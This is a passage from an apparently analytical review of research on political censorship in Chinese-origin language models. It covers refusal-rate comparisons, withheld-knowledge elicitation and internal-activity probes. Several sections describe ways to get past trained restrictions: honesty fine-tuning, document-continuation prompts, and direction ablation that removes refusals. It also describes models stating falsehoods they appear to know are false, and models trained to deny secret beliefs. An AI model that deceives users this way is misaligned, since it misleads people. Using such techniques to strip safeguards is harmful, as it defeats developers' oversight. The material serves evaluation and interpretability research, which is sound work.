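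A wrong answer like this may come from ignorance rather than censorship, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. Ignorance could also raise their refusal rate, because they identified refusals by searching short replies for set phrases that included "I do not know" as well as "I cannot".

In the first of three checks, Pan and Xu compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American groups, so Pan and Xu concluded that training text could not be the whole explanation. This check only covers refusals, though, and Chinese text may affect what a model says more than whether it answers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that all nine models it tested gave more state-aligned answers to Chinese prompts, by 3 to 26 percentage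 points, while several refused more often in English.

For the second check, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the law against domestic violence. They had confirmed that Baidu, China's censored search engine, covered each subject. The two groups of models differed much less on these questions. The difference should have remained if Chinese models were less capable or built for customers with different tastes. But subjects that Baidu covers probably also appear more often in Chinese training text, so gaps in that text could produce the same pattern.

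The third check compared release dates. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and the other Chinese models came out after. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain its openness.

Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The study is also dated, since seven of its nine models are from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, were tested in 2025. The ranking of topics by refusal rate may have held up better than the rates themselves. In their supplement, Pan and Xu report that BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as Tibet and Xinjiang, and rarely on Chinese leaders or historical events.

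#### Which models are in the sample

A comparison between countries also depends heavily on which models represent each country. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese and four American models for help with 58 political harms, such as rigging an election, and 58 non-political harms of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%, a difference of 24.1 points. On the non-political requests, the rates were 100% and 94.3%, a difference of 5.7 points. The gap between the Chinese and American models was therefore 18.4 points larger on political requests.

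Liu and colleagues calculated the same figure for all 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four, and 17 gave a result at least as large as the real split. When they left out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure fell from 18.4 to −0.9. Gemini refused 21% of the political requests, while GPT-5.5 refused 90%, about as many as the Chinese models.

Testing more models helps, but even 24 can be too few to establish a difference between groups. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests to gain power or take it from others, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds. Individual models refused between 1% and 35% of these requests. The odds of refusal were about 2.3 times as high for the Chinese models, but refusal rates varied so much within each group that the researchers could not rule out chance (*p* = 0.067).

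Another approach is to compare each model with an earlier version of itself. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested the pretrained and finished versions of models from seven developers by making them choose between countries in matched scenarios. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region. Both versions share their pretraining, so the shift must come from something the developer did later. But the test measured preferences rather than refusals, and it can't show whether a developer was following a law, a company policy or the tastes of the people who rated the answers.

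### The same request in three places

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues varied details within a single request. In the first version, an ordinary citizen asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan to oppose the Chinese government's new minimum-wage policy. In the second, the cities are Lyon and Marseille and the government is French. In the third, the cities are the fictional Riverton and Oakvale. Everything else stays the same.

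They wrote such requests on 18 policies, from pensions to online speech, and also varied whether the citizen supports or opposes the policy and whether the citizen organises other people or writes something alone. This gives 18 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 political requests. They added 12 requests about apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive, then sent all 228 to ten models in English and had two AI reviewers classify the replies. On a sample of 480 replies, the reviewers' labels agreed closely with those of human coders.

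The referent gap is the difference in refusal when only the country named in a request changes:

referent gap = refusal rate for requests about China − refusal rate for the same requests about another country

DeepSeek, for example, refused 65 of the 72 requests about China (90.3%) and 8 of the 72 about other countries (11.1%), so its referent gap is 79.2 percentage points.

| Model or group | China | Foreign country | Referent gap |
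|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58.3 |
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 37.5 |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 62.1 |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 22.9 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 14.6 |

The open-weight pair is the American Llama-3.1-8B and the Chinese Qwen2.5-7B. The four Chinese models refused 28.5% of requests about fictional cities, close to their rate for foreign ones, so naming a place doesn't alone account for the gap. Kimi gave a practical plan when a user asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed to official channels.

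These gaps are much too large to be the kind of noise that undermined Frank's eight-question screen. If the 144 requests are treated as independent, the standard error for DeepSeek's gap is about 5 points. The requests aren't fully independent, because each policy appears four times in each setting. Liu and colleagues allowed for this when they analysed the Chinese models together, and found a standard error of about 3 points.

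Doubao has the smallest referent gap of the four Chinese models and the highest refusal rate in both settings. Because it refused 61.1% of the foreign requests, its gap could not have exceeded 38.9 points. Ranking the four by gap alone would make Doubao look the least restricted on China, even though it refused all but one of the 72 requests about China. Evaluators should therefore always report both refusal rates with the gap.

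### Organising people or writing alone

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people act together, even when those posts supported the government. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models make the same distinction. The next table gives the four Chinese models' refusal rates in all three settings.

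| The citizen's position | Writes alone | Organises others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Refusal rates rose by 27 points on average when a request involved organising others, and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. The models refused to help organise supporters of the government more often than they refused to help a lone critic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply loyal to governments.

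The averages conceal large differences between companies. Organising raised the refusal rate by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but lowered it by 2 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's refusals depended almost entirely on whether a request concerned China, while Doubao's also depended on whether it involved a crowd. A regulator's general demand could explain both patterns, but the companies evidently ended up with different boundaries.

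Models might also refuse organisers more often because they are cautious about gathering people in general, so the experiment included apolitical events. Organising one of these raised refusal by only 8 points, about 19 points less than for political requests. But there were only 12 apolitical requests, and the difference isn't statistically clear once the analysis accounts for having only four models (*p* = 0.26). The American models' refusal rate was also 14.5 points higher for organisers than for lone writers.

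DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi can usually tell criticism from mobilisation, so inability to do so doesn't explain their broad refusals, including those of lone critics. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests, in Chinese, instead of carrying them out. These three correctly labelled 95% of the critical requests from lone writers as not mobilising anyone. Yet in the main experiment, which was in English, they had refused about a fifth of all the requests they labelled this way. Doubao sometimes refused even to classify a request. Across two wordings of the classification question, 61 of its 62 refusals concerned political organising in China.

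### What each pattern supports

If a model refuses a request equally often whichever country it concerns, the likely cause is general caution or a general value, such as staying out of politics. The referent gap can't separate these two causes, because both would produce a gap near zero. If the model refuses only when the request concerns China, the cause is more likely a boundary aimed at Chinese politics, because a disposition to avoid embarrassing any government should also affect requests about France.

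| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High refusal everywhere | General caution or a general value | A filter that reacts to words such as "strike" |
| High refusal for China, low elsewhere | A boundary aimed at Chinese politics | Concern for the user's safety, or a premise that seems false in China |
| High refusal for China and other authoritarian states | Concern about repression | Caution about any country with a bad reputation |
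| More refusal of organisers on either side | A boundary around collective action | General caution about crowds |

The second and third patterns look the same in this experiment because every real foreign country in it is a democracy. Organising a strike carries a much greater risk of arrest in Wuhan than in Lyon, and a model might refuse for that reason. The American models' gap of 22.9 points makes this explanation hard to dismiss, since their developers have no duty to protect the Chinese government. If the same concern accounts for 22.9 points of the Chinese models' 62-point gap, about 39 points remain. However, that subtraction compares models by origin, with only four in each group. Adding requests set in Vietnam, Iran or Saudi Arabia would be a better test.

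Other experiments confirm that mentioning China can make models from several countries respond more critically. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two technical policies out of 100 and changed only which government endorsed them. GPT-5's ratings averaged 80.5 with US endorsement and 66.6 with Chinese endorsement. DeepSeek's averaged about 85 in both cases when it was asked only for a number. When it also had to justify its rating, the averages were 74.8 for the United States and 61.5 for China, and it raised concerns about data sharing and trust. Each average comes from only 20 answers, but DeepSeek's lower ratings for China are the opposite of what loyalty to Beijing would produce.

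Martorell and colleagues likewise found that models refused more requests when the user or the affected party came from China or one of its allies, even when the request had nothing to do with power. They detected no difference between American and Chinese models in the direction of these effects. They note that the countries aligned with China in their test are poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than those aligned with the United States, so any of these traits may explain the effects.

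Concern for users probably isn't the main explanation for the Chinese models' gap, though. According to the published totals, the four models together refused 248 of 288 requests about China. In 72 of the 288, a citizen working alone wanted help writing in support of the government's policy. Even if the models refused all 216 of the others, they must have refused at least 32 of these 72, or 44%. Writing an article in favour of Beijing's pension plan doesn't expose anyone to arrest or embarrass the government. A loosely defined restriction on Chinese politics explains these refusals better than a wish to protect users or the state.

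#### Premises that seem false

Changing the country can also change whether a request makes sense. The requests to organise others, unlike the requests to write alone, describe the planned activity as lawful. A model may have learned that Chinese authorities seldom tolerate coordinated strikes, and it might decline because the description seems wrong.

In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues found this effect in a different task. They gave seven open-weight models pairs of invented war crimes in which the attacker and the victim swapped countries, and scored each model from 0 to 15 on how unevenly it treated the two versions. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 4.96 for countries in conflict or tension and 2.85 for control pairs, which were either fictional countries or peaceful neighbours such as Sweden and Norway. In 22% of the conflict pairs it disputed the premise of one version but not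 the other, for example by objecting that the events had never happened. Without the pairs in which it disputed a premise, its score fell to 3.27.

Telling the models to assume that the stated facts were accurate also made both Qwen models and MiniMax's model more even-handed. Liu and colleagues could add this instruction to their requests and see how much of the gap remains. Some of it probably would, since a false premise is a poor explanation for refusing to help someone write in support of a real government. The two Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China, by 1.6 and 2.4 points more than in their other conflict pairs. For every other model, the difference was at most 0.55 points.

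#### Filters and the language of the request

A referent gap also doesn't show where a boundary is. Some of the 62 points may come from filters, because Liu and colleagues counted filter blocks as refusals. The open-weight pair's 14.6-point gap suggests that some of the difference can come from the weights, but this gap is smaller than the American models' gap.

The language of the request also matters. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising others had almost the same effect as in English, but the Chinese models' referent gap fell from 62 points to 18. This is partly because the models more often gave heavily qualified or evasive help instead of refusing. Such replies made up about 22% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help raises the Chinese-language gap to 32 points, still about half the English one. The published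 results don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from fewer refusals about China and how much from more refusals about other countries.

### Taking the politics out of a prompt

Another way to test for political restrictions is to keep a prompt's subject and remove its political intent. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) started with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half came from a collection of prompts sensitive in China, which a language model had adapted to six countries. GPT-4o then extracted each prompt's topics, and the researchers inserted them into a neutral question, "Can you answer questions about...?"

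| Model | Refused the original | Refused the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

The refusal rates exclude replies that were irrelevant or made no sense. This hardly matters for most of the models, but 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the rewritten prompts were excluded. The 26.7% in the table is its refusal rate among the remaining 13%. It refused only 3.5% of all the rewritten prompts.

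Yadav and colleagues interpret their results in two conflicting ways. In their introduction, a drop in refusals suggests political censorship, because the model stops refusing once the political content is removed. In their analysis, they count the remaining refusals as censorship, because the rewritten question contains nothing harmful. Nearly all of Llama 3.3 70B's refusals disappeared, so its refusals are among the most political in the table under the first interpretation, while under the second it censors less than any other model there.

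Neither interpretation is well supported, because the rewriting changes the task as well as the politics. A request for a leaflet urging Tibetans to revolt might become "Can you answer questions about Tibet and protest?" The model no longer has to write political agitation and can simply answer "yes". It might then refuse the first question it is asked about Tibet. To isolate the effect of the politics, the rewritten prompt would have to ask for the same kind of work, such as a leaflet about a Tibetan music festival.

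The study also concludes that refusals don't differ across countries, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. But its models refused most often in Chinese and Russian contexts and least often in American and French ones. It pooled seven models, only two of them released by Chinese companies, which would shrink any gap confined to Chinese models. The prompts also differed in more than the names, because a language model wrote a new one for each country. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 2.5 refuses a question about China but answers its French counterpart.

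## Whether the model knows what it does not say

A model that claims nobody died in Beijing in June 1989 may have learned about the deaths and omitted them, may never have learned about them, or may treat the official account as true. An investigator can try to draw out facts the model omitted, but not facts it never learned. A model that treats the official account as true should also rely on it when answering other questions. For example, it might leave out Beijing when a medical historian asks which cities' hospitals treated many gunshot wounds in 1989.

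### Ninety questions on censored subjects

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) looked for withheld facts with 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, COVID-19 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. To choose the questions, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer each one five times, and GPT-4.1 score the answers for accuracy. They kept the 100 lowest-scoring questions and used ten of them to tune their methods, leaving 90. A false answer scored close to 0 and a refusal scored 50, so they mostly selected questions that Qwen answers falsely. The results therefore don't show how often Qwen gives false answers about Chinese politics in general.

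To get reference facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and split its answers into single claims. They kept claims that appeared at least three times and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. Each tested model then answered every question ten times. Gemini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and marked each reference fact as stated, missing or contradicted.

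Qwen3-32B averaged 42.8 and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averaged 17.2, compared with 94.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. About 37% of the larger Qwen model's answers and 45% of the smaller one's contradicted at least one reference fact.

The researchers then trained both models on conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last answer was honest and unbiased, and the assistant replies truthfully. Qwen3-32B wrote these conversations, none of which concerned the censored subjects. The scores rose to 52.0 for Qwen3-32B and 40.2 for the smaller model. The training didn't contain the missing facts, so, apart from lucky guesses, the models must already have had them.

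Another method left the weights unchanged and put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation. For each model, the table gives the share of reference facts that it stated correctly more often than it contradicted across ten answers.

| Model | Asked normally | After honesty training | After unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 77.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 73.2% | 49.7% |
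| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | not tested | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | not tested | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | not tested | 67.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 normally gave about a quarter of the facts but could give more than nine tenths, so it knew most of what it left out. No method removed all the false answers from any model.

These gains don't show that the models became more honest in general, because filling the conversation with ordinary chat also helped, as did training on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples. When the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit disappeared, though they ran this comparison on only the ten tuning questions. They suggest that the original answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values, or that further training may simply undo censorship training. Under either explanation, the facts were already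 in the weights.

The online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that GLM, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo scored high without any special method. The researchers chose questions that Qwen failed, so a model restricted on different subjects could do well on them and still withhold a great deal.

### Recognising a false answer

A model that can produce the truth may still fail to identify its own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by showing each Qwen model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asking whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Qwen3-32B rejected 80.9% of its untruthful answers and 8.3% of its truthful ones. With both kinds of answer weighted equally, its accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1-mini on the same answers. The smaller Qwen model rejected 95.5% of its untruthful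 answers and 29.0% of its truthful ones, though the 29.0% is imprecise because it had given few truthful answers.

These results are good evidence that the models can tell their better answers from their worse ones. They are weaker evidence that the models recognise particular statements as false, because the researchers also instructed them to reject answers that were biased or completely evasive. A model could reject a paragraph of official slogans for its tone without checking any of the facts. The results also exclude answers on which the honesty measures disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

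How the question was put mattered a great deal. When asked directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, Qwen3-32B admitted to problems in 77.6% of its untruthful answers and 27.0% of its truthful ones. The smaller model did so in only 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones, which is worse than guessing. Yet it had rejected nearly all of those same untruthful answers when they seemed to be someone else's. So a model that stands by a false statement may still be able to recognise it as false.

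### When a fact does not appear

If a model states a specific fact that the question didn't supply, it has probably learned that fact, but it may also know facts that it doesn't state because the investigator asked in the wrong way.

*The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a report on earlier work from the same research programme, describes a case like this. In November 2024 a driver killed 35 people outside a stadium in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, and China executed him the following January. When the investigators asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 about the attack, it first said there were no credible reports. It then gave the wrong month and added a stabbing that never happened. When they asked what became of the driver, it repeatedly said that no official information existed, and they concluded that it didn't know what had happened to him.

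An automated investigator later attempted the task using other forms of questioning. Kimi's answers then included the claim that the driver had been sentenced to death and was executed on 20 January 2025. That date doesn't appear in the published questions, so Kimi probably recalled it rather than agreeing with a suggestion. But Kimi had also invented details, so investigators can't treat everything a model eventually outputs as knowledge.

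The report also describes a long conversation about Falun Gong with Qwen3-30B. The questioner, who knew nothing about the movement, came away believing that the government had only prosecuted ordinary crimes. The report quotes Qwen3-32B, which did describe an independent tribunal's findings on forced organ harvesting, to show that such a model has the missing facts. However, Qwen3-32B has different weights, so its answers don't prove that Qwen3-30B has these facts.

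Giving the model a document can rule out ignorance. In another example from the report, a Qwen model with web search answered a question about the detention camps in Xinjiang. It cited five pages from sites including the *New York Times*, but still called the camps a Western lie. Since the search had given the model the other account, the denial came from how the model treated that account. It may have been withholding the information, or it may have judged the sources false.

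### Reasoning written before the answer

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles. They asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own interface, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. The interface blocked four requests and returned nothing for another eight. In 72 more cases (11.1% of the 646), the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the final answer contained none. These omissions were most common for topics about courts and policing, politics, and history.

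None of 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, produced an answer like this. That is weak evidence by itself, because if the comparison topics had the same 11.1% rate, the chance of seeing none in 20 would still be 0.889²⁰, or about 10%. The share of keywords in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer is stronger evidence. It was lower for the sensitive topics, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

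To find out what R1 had left out of its answers, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and had V3 write an answer from it. V3's answers contained words such as "government", "data" and "transparency" that were often missing from R1's. On topics about particular events, R1 also used "oversight", "media" and "law" less often than V3. On broader issues, it more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*.

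Some of these differences may have nothing to do with censorship, because V3 is a different model and was writing from R1's notes. The word most often missing from R1's answers was "comment", followed closely by words such as "objective" and "dimension". These words look like parts of a plan to comment objectively on several dimensions of a topic, and V3 may have copied them into its answer. A keyword in R1's reasoning is also weak evidence of knowledge, because the keywords came from the question. R1 could have repeated a protest's name without knowing anything about the protest.

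Written reasoning is also missing in some cases where it would be most useful, such as the questions in *R1dacted* on which R1 skipped it. If the reasoning is slanted too, the comparison shows no loss. This may have happened with the historical topics. About a quarter triggered censorship, but R1's answers stayed close to the ones V3 wrote from R1's reasoning.

Even complete reasoning is text the model produces, so it may leave out some of the computation behind the answer, and developers can train it like any other output. Cooney, Africa and Irving make this point in *Did you lie?* (2026) about models they had trained to reason about a secret and then deny it. The reasoning they read might have been another learned habit, so they also tested whether the models used the secret in new tasks. Letting a model reason doesn't necessarily make it more truthful. In Casademunt and colleagues' test,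 Qwen3-32B scored 42.1 with reasoning and 42.8 without it.

### From stating a fact to believing it

A model may state a fact without believing it, since it can learn to reproduce both official and critical accounts of June 1989. Cooney and colleagues distinguish three results of training a model to say something false. The model may still believe the truth, which is the only case they count as lying. It may have come to believe the falsehood, or it may have learned the sentence as a "conditioned reflex" without any sense that it is false.

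*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) offers a practical definition of belief that covers some of these cases. Suppose a prompt pressures a model into saying something false, for example by hinting at the wrong answer to an exam question. The model counts as believing the right answer if it very probably gives that answer when the hint is removed and nothing else pushes it towards that answer. Political censorship is harder to test this way because the pressure comes from the model's training and the subject itself triggers it. An investigator can't remove the subject and still ask about it. The methods Casademunt and colleagues used change much more than one hint, and they may introduce pressure of their own.

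#### The role-playing objection

A prompt can suggest a character, and the model may then say whatever that character would say. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, one of the most effective methods was to have a model continue a document that contrasted a censored Chinese assistant with an unbiased one. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often added new questions about Taiwan, Hong Kong or Xinjiang, with both an official answer and a critical one. The models have evidently learned which subjects China censors, but their answers don't show which account, if either, they believe. They may also be playing a role when they give the official answers, that of an assistant from a Chinese company.

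This objection is much stronger against claims about belief than against claims about knowledge. A role can change which facts a model states, but the model can't reliably supply a specific fact it never learned. One of the reference facts is that Charter 08, the manifesto for which China imprisoned Liu Xiaobo, took inspiration from Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. A model told to criticise China might invent a general accusation, but it is unlikely to produce that connection by chance. Role-playing also doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-32B, asked plain questions with no special prompt, stated 45% of the reference facts in an average answer.

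In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how far models commit to a role. They had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, then examined false claims those figures would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. In one test, they told the model that many experts disagreed and checked whether it still maintained the claim. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

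After light training on a character's answers, Llama 3.3 70B defended 14% of the false claims and reasoned from 34.5% of them. After deeper training on the character's outlook, it defended 62% and reasoned from 70%. The light training barely changed the internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, and the deeper training changed it somewhat more. A role may therefore become more like a belief with further training. Developers may have trained a censored model on the official account deeply enough for this to happen, so it isn't safe to assume that the model secretly believes the critics.

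A challenge alone is a poor test of whether a censored model believes its answer, because the model should keep giving the same answer whether it believes it or was thoroughly trained to say it. When the questioner in *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms* pressed Qwen3-30B for an honest view, the model promised not to lie, then blamed Falun Gong itself for the harm its members had suffered.

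Whether a model uses a fact in other tasks is more informative. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a hidden belief about the user's gender. One of them assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When it translated a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, it used feminine word endings. On new tasks like this, the models relied on the hidden belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

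The medical historian's question about gunshot wounds is a similar test for June 1989. If a model that denies the deaths includes Beijing in its answer, it is using a fact that it won't state directly. If it names Bucharest, where a revolution turned violent that December, but omits Beijing, it may believe the official account, or its restriction may also cover this question.

### Facts taken from another model

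Tests of withheld knowledge also depend on a list of what is true. Casademunt and colleagues took their list from GPT-4.1-mini, so a model gets no credit for an accurate fact that GPT-4.1-mini rarely mentions. A second model checked the claims, but two Western models trained on similar text can share a mistake. Some of the listed facts are interpretations. One is that public suspicion deepened because Hong Kong's authorities didn't hold a transparent investigation into police violence at a metro station in 2019. A model could dispute that cause without denying that the violence happened.

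Scoring answers against a list of facts can also miss errors. One of the published answers gives the wrong name for Liu Xiaobo's wife, but the record shows no contradicted facts, presumably because her name wasn't on the list. The answer's overall score was only 30 out of 100, so using more than one measure helps.

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six newer models the same 90 questions, but didn't use a list of facts. They counted an answer as deceptive if Claude Haiku 4.5 was more than 90% confident that it contained a falsehood. This label shows that an answer is probably false, but not that the model knew the correct answer. The larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer of these falsehoods. They may be less restricted, or they may slant their answers by leaving facts out, which this label wouldn't count.

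*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a true statement with those it assigns to several false alternatives. It uses 31 facts on eight sensitive subjects, checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources rather than another model. An 8-billion-parameter model assigned the highest probability to the true statement that China sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989. But it assigned a higher probability to a false statement than to the true one that China censors discussion of the massacre. The second example used more provocative wording and also tested a different fact, so the two examples can't show which difference affected the result. A fairer comparison would test the same fact in both neutral and provocative wording.

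## Reading and altering a model's internal activity

Anyone who has a model's weights can examine the numbers it computes before it answers. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every piece of text (4,096 numbers in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). These lists are the model's internal activity. Researchers look for patterns in them that accompany sensitive questions, then alter a pattern to see whether the answer changes.

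### How a probe is trained

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from this activity. Frank trained his on 48 prompts, half on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Tibet, and half on comparable subjects elsewhere. He ran each prompt through the model and recorded the numbers at its last word, before the model had written anything. The probe gives each of the 4,096 numbers a weight, adds up the weighted numbers, and labels the prompt sensitive if the total passes a cut-off. This formula sets the weights:

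*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

Here *X* holds the 48 lists of numbers, *y* holds the correct labels, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a small penalty that discourages large weights.

Frank tested nine open-weight models, and his probes sorted all 48 political prompts correctly at every layer he checked. In Qwen3-8B, probes for food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music were also perfect, so the political result doesn't show that the models have a special detector for Chinese politics. Frank then shuffled the labels on the political prompts, so that "sensitive" no longer matched their content, and the probe still reached 100% at almost every layer.

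If three points on a sheet of paper don't lie in a row, a straight line can split them into any two groups. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for up to 4,097 points, and Frank had 48. A probe with so many weights and so few examples can fit almost any labels, so a perfect score on its training prompts is no evidence that the model represents the concept.

### Testing on a new topic

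Frank solved this problem by training each probe on five of his six topics and testing it on the sixth, leaving out each topic once. A probe that has only memorised its examples should do no better than chance on new ones. In a similar test on prompts left out of training, probes trained on shuffled labels did fall to about 50% accuracy. Probes trained on the correct labels remained highly accurate when tested on a topic left out of training.

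| Model | Average accuracy on the topic left out | Weakest topic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | None |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | None |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 100% | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Tiananmen, 94% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Tiananmen, 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | Xinjiang, 88% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Tiananmen, 81% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 93.8% | Xinjiang, 75% |

The ranking means little because, judging by the percentages, Qwen3-8B's probe made one mistake and the two weakest probes made three or four each. Frank also reported each probe's score at its best layer. When he averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, most scores barely changed, but GLM-4 fell to 78.8% and Phi to 83.3%.

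It is also unclear whether the probes detect political sensitivity or just China. The sensitive prompts concern Chinese politics and the controls do not, so a probe could succeed on a new topic by recognising China. Testing the probes on harmless questions about China, such as ones about its railways, would help to separate the two explanations. A follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), provides some evidence that the activity reflects more than a keyword. It reports that the same word gave different scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the question framed it.

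What the probes detect doesn't determine how a model answers, since they worked equally well on Qwen2.5-7B, which answered mostly with propaganda, and on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which rarely did.

### Subtracting a direction

To find out whether a behaviour depends on a pattern, a researcher has to change the pattern. Frank averaged the activity for the sensitive prompts, averaged it for the controls, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that points from ordinary questions towards sensitive ones. If *v* is this direction scaled to length 1 and *h* is the model's activity on some question, the product *h* · *v* measures how far the activity extends along the direction. Direction ablation subtracts that part:

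*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

If the model's activity were two numbers instead of 4,096, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activity (3, 4) would leave (0, 4). The part of the activity at right angles to the direction stays the same. If removing a direction stops the model from refusing, but removing unrelated directions doesn't, its refusals depended on that direction.

Frank used three unrelated directions as controls: one for sentiment, one for formality and one chosen at random. He reports that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in every model. The table shows the number of refusals before removal and the largest change any control produced.

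| Model | Refusals before any change | Largest change from a control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 48 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 of 48 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 48 | 4 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 2 of 48 | 2 |

The controls are convincing for Qwen3-8B, where they hardly changed anything. They can't establish much for Phi or the distilled R1, because a control changed the number of refusals by at least the model's original total. In Phi, removing the sentiment direction raised refusals from three to seven.

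The result for Qwen3-8B depends on which prompts define the direction. A direction based on Tiananmen alone cut refusals of Tiananmen questions from about 100% to zero. One based on eight topics lowered refusals on a wider set of questions only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusals disappeared.

Frank had also used some of the Tiananmen questions to choose the strength of the change, so he repeated the experiment with ten separate questions. But the unaltered model had answered all ten, so this check couldn't show that ablation removes refusals. In his tests on Qwen3-8B, Frank also subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses it. The model may have been responding to that reversal rather than to the component's removal.

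### Better answers and wrong events

A model that stops refusing may still answer incorrectly, so Frank had people read the models' answers. He removed the political direction from GLM-4, Phi-4-mini, the distilled R1 and Qwen3-8B, and concludes that the first three then answered accurately. In the 96 answers he reports from this group, 20 of 32 were accurate or partly factual before the change and 24 of 32 after it. Evasions that followed the official line fell from six to four. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the improvement of 12.5 percentage points is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The clearer finding is that the change did no obvious harm, since none of the altered answers described the wrong event.

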